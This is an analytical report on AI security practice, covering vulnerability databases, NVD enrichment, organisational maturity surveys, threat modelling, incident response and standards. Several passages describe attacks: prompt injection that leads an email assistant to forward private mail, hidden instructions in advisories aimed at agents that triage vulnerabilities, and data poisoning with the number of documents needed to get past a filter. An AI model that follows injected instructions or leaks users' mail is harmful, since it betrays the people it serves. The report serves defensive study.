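The discussions are more useful as an early warning. In the Ultralytics case, developers noticed that the published package differed from its source code and worked out the attack in a thread with more than 150 contributions. The discussions also give a rough idea of what the databases miss. About 16% of the issues that Nguyen and colleagues found in their sample concerned models or data, including malicious outputs and leaks of sensitive information.

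### What attackers exploit

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. The security company Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products from 50 vendors, and found that 11 of them were in the catalogue by 19 August 2026. CISA had added one in May 2025 and the other ten since March 2026, so recorded exploitation of AI software is rare but increasing.

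Six of the 11 are in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. These flaws generally let people run code or workflows without proper checks on who they were or what they were allowed to run. Two more are in LiteLLM, which gives programs a single connection to many companies' models, and one of them is an SQL injection. Ray and MLflow, which developers use to run and manage machine-learning work, have one each. The last is in Trivy, a security scanner that Expel lists under LiteLLM, so the total depends on what counts as AI.

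An attacker can exploit any of the flaws that Expel describes in detail without manipulating what a model has learned. An attacker who can run any command on a Langflow server has little reason to spend days crafting a prompt. Expel also tracks 50 CVEs associated with Claude and attributes the exposure entirely to the agent tools around the model.

Expel's headline figure is that 4.2% of AI vulnerabilities show evidence of exploitation, but this is much weaker than the count of 11 catalogue entries, which make up less than 1% of the CVEs Expel tracks. The 4.2% comes from the 33 CVEs Expel chose to profile in ten products, six for Langflow and three for each of the others. Expel also counts published demonstrations and high EPSS scores as evidence, and neither shows that an attack has happened.

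CISA adds a vulnerability to the catalogue only if it has a CVE identifier. Even a jailbreak that attackers used every day would not appear there if no CNA had assigned it one.

Incident reports don't have this limit, but they mix attacks with accidents. OWASP found few recorded incidents of prompt injection, for example, while Coker reports that misinformation is among the risks with the most incidents. A chatbot can mislead someone without any attacker, so a security team can't use that result to judge how often criminals attack models. For leaks of sensitive information, OWASP found that practitioners' level of concern closely matches the number of recorded incidents, although many of those leaks also start with a user's mistake.

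### Few attacks or poor detection

The small number of recorded attacks on models has two main explanations. Attackers may rarely attempt them, or victims may rarely notice and report them. We can't tell which is right from the records alone. Ten recorded prompt injection attacks would imply 20 in total if half of attacks get reported, and 1,000 if only 1% do.

Attackers have easier options, as the Langflow cases show. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) makes the related argument that researchers had concentrated on attacks that use a model's gradients to calculate the best change to an input, whereas real attackers mostly use simpler tricks. The cropped and blurred phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe fit this pattern.

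But the phishing case also supports the second explanation. Researchers found those pages by going through samples that the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed pages that fooled it completely. Nobody files a CVE request or an incident report for each blurred logo, so attacks on models may be routine in phishing and spam yet almost absent from the databases.

Prompt injection can be hard to notice for a different reason. When an email assistant forwards private mail to a stranger, it uses a function it has permission to use, and the message appears in the mail log as an ordinary one from the user's account. To trace that message to the sentence in an earlier email that caused it, an investigator would need records of what the model read. OWASP's explanation, that security teams stop most attacks, could also be true.

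The databases probably record few attacks that need gradients or access to training because few occur, since they take skill and simpler methods often work. For crude evasion, poor recording seems to matter more. Prompt injection is somewhere in between, and agents have only recently gained enough access to make it profitable, so past incidents may be a poor guide to the next few years. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by searching their agents' old logs for injected instructions, including ones that failed. This would count attempts, which is not possible with CVE records or the KEV catalogue.

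### Fewer complete records from the NVD

NIST aimed to enrich every CVE record in the National Vulnerability Database until 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

The NVD now prioritizes vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue and in software that the federal government uses. The Hacker News (2026) reports a third priority, "critical software", which includes programs that run with high privileges or control access to data.

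Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. It moved most of the backlog from before March 2026 into the same group. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will consider the request as resources allow.

AI did not cause the original backlog. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces it to February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed before a replacement was ready. CISA, which had paid about half of the NVD's costs the year before, had also stopped contributing money. NIST promised to clear the backlog by September 2024, which required processing about 6,200 records a month. It never processed more than 5,000 a month, and the backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end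 of 2025.

The new policy will affect AI frameworks unevenly. A widely used framework such as PyTorch could qualify because federal agencies use it, and an agent platform with broad access to a company's data might count as critical software. A small open-source agent tool may meet neither test. If someone finds a serious bug in such a tool, the NVD will list it but may not add a machine-readable statement of the affected versions until attackers exploit the bug and CISA adds it to the catalogue. Even then there may be a delay. The Office of Inspector General considered one working day a reasonable time to enrich a newly exploited vulnerability, and NIST missed that standard for 34% of such vulnerabilities between February 2024 and December 2025.

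The missing product statement matters more than the missing score. Without it, a company that relies on NVD data may have the vulnerable tool installed and get no warning. Nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program were including severity scores in their submissions by August 2025, but even large companies have trouble writing product statements in NIST's format. CISA wrote them for a few months and stopped in December 2024, which left NIST as the only government source.

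Commercial scanners fill some of the gap. Expel checked whether three major scanners could identify the 33 AI vulnerabilities it profiled, and found average coverage of about 60%. Coverage was 94% for the AI vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, but only 22% for the three in Hugging Face software. Scanner companies, like the NVD, seem to prioritize AI flaws that attackers have already exploited.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the supplier has provided one. Under that rule, EchoLeak might have had only Microsoft's score of 9.3, without the NVD's 7.5. Customers lose a second opinion on suppliers' scores, which NIST warned may be biased. But specialists' scores can also be inconsistent. In a test by the Office of Inspector General, pairs of specialists scored 69 vulnerabilities with CVSS 3.1 and gave the same set of answers for only eight.

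Researchers who count AI vulnerabilities will also have less data. Girnus and colleagues had severity scores for just over half of their 6,086 records and weakness types for only 664, so their ranking of common weaknesses was already based on about a ninth of the records.

### Bugs that AI finds

AI also affects the databases as a tool for finding bugs. If an AI tool discovers a buffer overflow in an office printer, the database gains a record of a flaw that has nothing to do with AI. Headlines about "AI vulnerabilities" often don't distinguish flaws found by AI from flaws in AI products, though a flaw can be both.

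The Next Web reports that VulnCheck, a security company, identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers may exploit AI-found bugs somewhat more or less often than others. In VulnCheck's figures, published CVEs rose 45% from one half-year to the next, while known exploited vulnerabilities rose 10%.

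The Office of Inspector General projected in May that the total for 2026 would pass 60,000, nearly ten times the figure a decade earlier. If VulnCheck's growth rate holds, that projection will be much too low.

At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, speakers described AI-written vulnerability reports that contained invented evidence, and others about files and functions that did not exist in the software. Some participants were receiving ten times as many reports as before. Obviously false reports had become rarer, but this saved little work, because a false report now often looks as professional as a real one and takes longer to dismiss. A CNA that doesn't catch a false report could publish a record for a vulnerability that doesn't exist, and every company that uses the product might then waste time on it.

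Some of the checking is easy to automate. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine are developing a tool called MINT, which checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist before a maintainer has to read it. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports often exaggerate severity, and that models do better when they answer each CVSS question separately than when they produce a score directly. AI tools also help with the extra work by drafting records and reproducing bugs, but most participants still had more to do overall than before.

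Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against treating the growth as a catastrophe. The CVE Program exists to name vulnerabilities, and more names can just mean that people are finding and documenting more of the flaws that already existed. He is right about risk, since attackers use only a small share of the flaws. But volunteers who maintain open-source projects still have to answer every report, whether or not an attacker would ever use the flaw.

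The pilot that lets leading AI companies issue CVE identifiers is meant to improve quality at the source. It is due to run for six months and end with a formal review. The CVE Program requires participants to:

- provide evidence that others can reproduce
- assign a weakness type and give the affected versions
- suggest a fix or mitigation where feasible, unless the maintainer doesn't want one
- check for duplicates and leave products to their own suppliers' CNAs where these exist

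A supplier that is not a CNA can choose one to issue the identifier. If nobody has published the record after 72 hours, the AI company can do so itself, which leaves little time for a volunteer who has received a dozen reports in the same week.

Records that meet these requirements would already include some of the details that the NVD no longer adds for low-priority software. The pilot could therefore help users of small AI frameworks. But it concerns bugs that AI companies find, and does nothing to bring flaws in those companies' own models into the CVE system.

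### NIST asks what to change

NIST held a public consultation on the NVD from 12 August to 13 October 2026. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, Poireault (2026) reports that the consultation had 30 questions and that NIST considers periodic scanning and manual repair increasingly inadequate. Most of the consultation concerns speed and volume, so it mainly responds to the use of AI to find bugs.

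The American National Standards Institute's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment shaped by AI. Product names may be the most useful place to start. For example, nobody can find the Kiro Web record by searching the product field for the models involved. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* says that NIST is already revising its naming scheme for products, mainly to describe hardware better. A standard way to name a model, its version and the model it was fine-tuned from would help even if CNAs continued to issue identifiers only for applications.

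NIST is also building AI tools, including one called V-etalon, to do some of the enrichment. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September presentation on an AI agent workflow for the NVD, with early results. These tools might eventually let the NVD enrich the records it now skips. But an agent doing an analyst's job would have to read web pages that anyone can write. An attacker could publish an advisory with a hidden instruction to understate a flaw's severity or leave out an affected version. A speaker at the CVE Program's forum similarly warned that people can manipulate models that sort vulnerability reports. The NVD's usual second check would catch some of these errors, but if a person has to check every record carefully, the agent will save less time.

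## How mature AI security practice is

Better public records help only if someone in each organisation reads and acts on them. A mature security practice has repeatable processes, assigned people with the training and tools to carry them out, and measured results. For a web server, a scanner might run every night, a named administrator test and install the patches, and a manager see how many days each patch took. Surveys since 2020 suggest that few organisations have anything comparable for a system like the email assistant.

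### Early surveys and interviews

Conventional software security matured partly because of a crisis. In 2001, a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server by exploiting a buffer overflow caused by an error in a single line of code. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and paired its developers with security specialists. This work led to a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). According to *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database. Other changes between those versions may also have contributed to the declines.

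Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft studied whether organisations protected their machine-learning systems as carefully as their conventional software. They interviewed people at 28 organisations, usually one model developer and one person responsible for security. These organisations should have had better security than average, because 18 had more than 1,000 employees and 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity.

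All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems was important to their business. But of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure those systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

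Later studies asked practitioners more about what they knew and had seen. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people, recruited mainly through direct messages and online communities. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% said they knew about all three.

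Of the respondents, 17.3% said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five people clearly described evasion or poisoning, and two of them doubted that it was deliberate. In one of the clearer cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. A firewall would not have stopped them, and a security team might not have thought of the labellers as possible attackers.

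Grosse and colleagues also found that organisations had more defences if they had experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference. These findings are only correlations, but they would be consistent with organisations adding defences after something goes wrong.

Interviews give a better idea of what practitioners misunderstood. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. One thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the company's model, although the attacker could have uploaded poisoned data as an ordinary user. Another was not worried about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it, but the company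 could have missed attacks if nobody was looking for them.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The strongest sign of progress is that the share of organisations assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In 2026, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once.

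The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices to manage the risks.

The two surveys differ in both their respondents and their questions. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the World Economic Forum's 804 respondents as senior executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and the public sector in 92 countries. The British sample represents ordinary businesses, most of them very small, and the 31% figure includes some businesses that had not started using AI. The World Economic Forum asked only whether an organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools". A company could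 truthfully answer yes whether it sends each supplier a questionnaire or hires adaptive attackers to test the tools.

*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), however, cites research by IBM, which sells security products, in which the share of organisations that require IT approval for new AI tools fell from 45% to 38%. That share could fall even if more organisations assess their tools, because a security team may check every tool it knows about while other employees start using new ones without asking.

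The British survey also shows how much of the problem has nothing to do with AI:

| Practice | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal policy on cybersecurity risks | 36% | 89% |
| Board-level responsibility for cybersecurity | 31% | 68% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 76% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 84% |

A business with no incident plan is unlikely to have one for its AI email assistant. Large businesses have most of the conventional security practices, so they can fairly be judged on whether they have extended those practices to AI.

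More organisations have a formal process for AI security than in 2020, and executives take the subject more seriously. There is much less evidence that organisations have become better at stopping attacks. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 interviews with a comparable sample, and none of these recent surveys measured whether an organisation could detect a prompt injection or how long it would take to respond.

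### Threat modelling

A *threat model* describes what attackers might want, what they can reach and what they could do with it. For a web server, a security team might draw the path from the internet to the database and mark each place where untrusted data enters. For an AI system, the team also needs to mark the training data, any model that came from another company, and everything the model reads while running.

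Published research is only a rough guide to which attacks belong in a threat model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to one of their AI projects. In 32.8% of projects, outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs, but could not access the weights or training data. In 25.1%, they had no access at all. Only 4.1% of projects gave outsiders the access needed to calculate an evasion attack from the weights, while 34.6% gave them the access needed for an evasion attack without the weights.

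About 16% of the practitioners allowed an outsider fewer than 100 queries and another 16% allowed an unlimited number, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range many published evasion attacks needed. A company that knows its query limit can therefore disregard some attacks for now, but it has to check again as attackers learn to use fewer queries.

Organisations can easily overlook some of the access outsiders have to their systems. In the same survey, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. But about one in six of that group took more than half of the data from public sources, and 48.1% of all participants fine-tuned models from other organisations. Both are routes for poisoning that would be left out of a threat model in which the training data is labelled "internal".

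Grosse and colleagues collected these answers in mid-2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about agents. Connecting a new tool to an agent may take only a few minutes, and it changes the damage an attacker can do through that agent. Companies still need a reliable way to trigger a new threat model when this happens, much as a change to a program's code triggers new tests.

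### Secure development

In conventional development, each code change usually triggers automatic tests, and a failed test can block the release. Kumar and colleagues wanted developers to run attacks on models in the same way. In 2020 they found little guidance on secure coding for machine learning. Of the main frameworks, only TensorFlow gathered guidance on ordinary software attacks in one place and linked to tools for testing models against attacks.

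Tools for attacking models are now much better, although passing a test is still little evidence of safety against attacks nobody has tried. A more awkward problem is that these tests have no pass mark. A developer knows not to release a web server that crashes when it receives an overlong request. But if 2% of prompt injections succeed against a new version of an email assistant, compared with 3% against the old one, the new version is better and may still be unsafe to release if it can forward emails. Somebody has to choose an acceptable rate for each set of tools the assistant can use before the test, or the team will be tempted to accept whatever rate it gets.

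Many companies also rely on outside developers for security. Security analysts told Kumar and colleagues that they expected the algorithms in popular frameworks to be secure already, because large companies published them. One customer of a hosted machine-learning service expected the provider to take care of robustness. Customers can reasonably expect a provider to handle bugs in its own servers, but the provider can't know which tools a customer will connect to the model. Few businesses check such assumptions. According to DSIT, 15% of UK businesses review the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% look further along the supply chain.

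### Monitoring

Computers in a well-run company record events such as a new program starting and send those records to a central system that looks for suspicious patterns. Analysts can write detection rules in a shared format called Sigma, so other companies can use them to protect themselves. Analysts also exchange *indicators of compromise*, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file.

Indicators are harder to define for AI because fine-tuning changes a model's fingerprint and an attacker can reword an injected instruction. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews what a shared collection of indicators would need to contain. It therefore discusses ways to measure how similar a new file or prompt is to a known one. Someone still has to set the threshold for a match, and a stricter threshold gives analysts fewer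 harmless files and prompts to review but lets more reworded attacks through.

Existing sources would add little useful detail to such a collection. Most entries in the AI Incident Database, for example, include basic facts such as a title and date, but contributors often leave out optional ones such as the attacker's intent.

A company can log more about its own systems. For the email assistant, it could record the model's version and whether a person approved each action, as well as what the model read and which tools it requested. The logs would contain copies of private mail, so the company would have to restrict access and delete them after a time.

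Collecting such records is easier than interpreting them. Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that security analysts could not see how machine-learning systems were operating. An analyst who can recognize a normal log-in may not know what a normal day's activity is for an agent that makes thousands of tool requests.

### Incident response

After a ransomware attack, responders find out which other machines the infected one reached, disconnect them, and keep them for examination. If a company discovers that its AI email assistant has forwarded a confidential contract to a stranger, the equivalent steps involve several kinds of expert.

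| Step | Ransomware on a computer | Injection in the email assistant | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the extent | Trace the machine's connections | Find every inbox with the same message and every assistant that acted on it | Security team, application developers |
| Contain the attack | Disconnect the machines | Turn off forwarding or the whole assistant | Application developers, whoever owns the service |
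| Find the cause | Examine the disks and logs | Repeat the attack on the same model version with the same prompt | Machine-learning engineers, security team |
| Repair | Rebuild the machines, install patches | Limit the tools, add a filter, change the model | Application developers, model's provider |
| Check the repair | Scan for the malware and the old version | Try many variations of the attack | Security testers, machine-learning engineers |

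An attack on a model can be hard to contain because other systems may depend on the model. Turning off an assistant that also answers customers, for example, stops customer service. The cause can also be hard to find, because a hosted model may have changed since the attack. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues could not say which evidence responders should collect. They listed possibilities including the model file, its inputs, the training data and the logs, and noted that the right choice depends on where the model runs.

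This gap was still open in 2026. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Response plans for AI incidents came third for cost-effectiveness, and systems for sharing information about incidents came second for importance. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that would profit from other recommendations, mostly those on testing, auditing and standards, so this conflict is less of a reason to doubt the ranking of response plans.

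A company could test its response before a standard plan exists. It could send a harmless injection to a test account without warning the staff, and time how long they take to notice it, turn off the forwarding function and find any other copies. Repeating the test would measure any improvement, such as a drop from two days to two hours.

### Between the security team and the machine-learning team

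Machine-learning engineers may leave attackers to the security team, which in turn assumes that the engineers are responsible for how a model behaves. Four of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed considered attacks on machine learning someone else's responsibility. One called it a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the client was more likely to be the weak point. The interviewees did not treat ordinary security threats this way.

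Large systems have more than two teams. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists eight groups that may be responsible for a defence, from data engineers and model trainers to compliance officers and system operators. In the forwarding attack, the application developers may have given the assistant too many tools, the model's trainers may not have taught it to resist injections, and the security team may not have checked the assistant's logs. Each group could reasonably say that another should have stopped the attack.

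Training might help the groups see the same problem. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that professionals with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with concern. But the survey had only 12 participants, and the result for machine-learning experience narrowly missed the usual cut-off, so the difference between the two backgrounds may be due to chance.

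In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, people who knew more about attacks on machine learning rated those attacks as more relevant. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that the security of machine-learning systems still depends largely on what individual practitioners happen to know, and that universities teach them little about the subject.

Few specialists understand both security and machine learning, so most companies can't fill this gap by hiring. They could copy Microsoft's 2002 approach and pair people who each know half of the subject. Each AI system also needs one named owner with the authority to turn off its tools, even at night or on a weekend. Otherwise, the assistant may forward more mail while teams decide who is responsible.

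### The main standards and frameworks

Several organisations have published guidance that could turn these habits into requirements. NIST's SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, extends the agency's framework for secure software development to AI. Its recommendations include protecting training data and weights from tampering, checking data before use and testing models for weaknesses. It covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating them, so it is of little use to a company that buys a finished assistant and needs to monitor it.

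EN 304 223, a December 2025 standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles for securing AI, from design to the disposal of models and data. It developed from a British government code of practice. The standard assigns requirements to particular roles, such as the developer or the organisation that operates the system. This is useful for teams that disagree about who should do what, although a company still has to decide which employees fill each role.

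NIST's Cyber AI Profile is meant to help organisations fit AI into their existing security programmes. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, on 16 December 2025. The profile follows the structure of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies use to organise their security work (NIST, *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, 2025). It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is about flaws in AI systems themselves. NIST began reviewing comments after the comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and planned a fuller public draft for later that year.

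NIST is also preparing more specific guidance called *control overlays*. Its main catalogue, SP 800-53, contains hundreds of security controls, such as limits on who can use an account. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. With these overlays, an administrator who already uses SP 800-53 could secure an agent without learning a new framework.

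MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods, with case studies, rather than a list of requirements. It follows the style of ATT&CK, the catalogue that security teams use for conventional attacks. Kumar and colleagues asked for such a catalogue in 2020, and Microsoft and MITRE released the first version later that year. Krawczyk and colleagues consider it more suitable for daily security work than general guidance is, because companies can feed it directly into their threat-intelligence systems. A team can use it to identify which attacks to consider, but not to determine how often each one occurs or whether a particular system can resist it.

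OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment, from August 2025, is the closest of the six to a direct measure of maturity. It adapts an older OWASP model for software and has three levels of maturity in eight areas, including governance, data management, design, testing and operations. A company can use it to find, for example, that it has good rules for data but no plan for incidents. The level mainly reflects how well a company organises its work rather than whether attacks fail. A team that runs and documents the same fixed set of attacks before every release has a repeatable process, but an adaptive attacker may still defeat its model.

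### Could an auditor test one requirement?

SP 800-218A tells developers to analyse data for signs of poisoning before they train a model on it. An auditor can easily check whether this happened. The developer should be able to show which program or person examined each dataset, when, what they found, and what they did about it. The auditor should pick a few datasets and ask for the results, because a written promise to examine the data isn't enough.

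Checking whether the analysis works is harder. An auditor can test this by planting poisoned documents in a copy of the data. If the auditor adds 100 gibberish documents like the ones Souly and colleagues used, and the developer's filter removes all of them, then by the statistical rule of three the auditor can be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than about 3% of such documents.

Such a filter makes an attack harder. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data and 3% get past the filter, the attacker has to plant about 8,300. That would still be only about one in 31,000 of the documents that the largest model in the experiment trained on. The auditor also has to count how many clean documents the filter removes, because a filter that rejects everything would also let no poisoned documents through.

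The test measures only how well the filter catches poison that resembles the planted documents. An attacker who writes natural-looking text might get past the same filter every time, and no sample can rule out unknown poison in a dataset. An auditor can therefore check whether the developer did the required work and how well the filter catches known attacks, but can't certify that the data are clean. The requirement would be easier to enforce if it set a maximum miss rate for a collection of poisoned documents that auditors kept secret and changed regularly.

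### Ordinary security failures

Many specialists believe that most AI security failures are ordinary security failures. Recorded attacks support this view, since attackers who target AI products have mostly exploited ordinary bugs in the surrounding software. In March 2026, for example, attackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, which didn't require manipulating a model. *Governing at Machine Speed* reports that the attackers collected passwords and other credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed.

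When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about the most pressing security problems in AI, 35 of the problems they named concerned ordinary security, such as access control, and 21 concerned attacks on machine learning. One participant wrote that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent".

These answers are from 2022, before many companies gave language models access to email and other tools. Records also undercount attacks on models if nobody keeps the logs that would reveal them. So the view is well supported for attacks people have noticed, but could become less accurate as agents spread.

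Conventional security practice is still a good guide to what most organisations should pay for first. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, only 34% of UK businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and 47% use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Fixing these gaps protects AI systems as well as other systems. Some ordinary measures, such as least privilege (giving users and programs only the access they need), also limit the damage from model flaws.

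Which security measures a company should pay for next depends on what its AI system can do. A company that uses a chatbot only to draft advertisements probably needs no more. One whose agent reads messages from strangers and can send money should also pay for adaptive testing, detailed logs and incident rehearsals, because patches and passwords won't stop the agent from following a malicious instruction in an ordinary email. Companies that train models also have a duty to protect and check their training data, because their customers usually can't.
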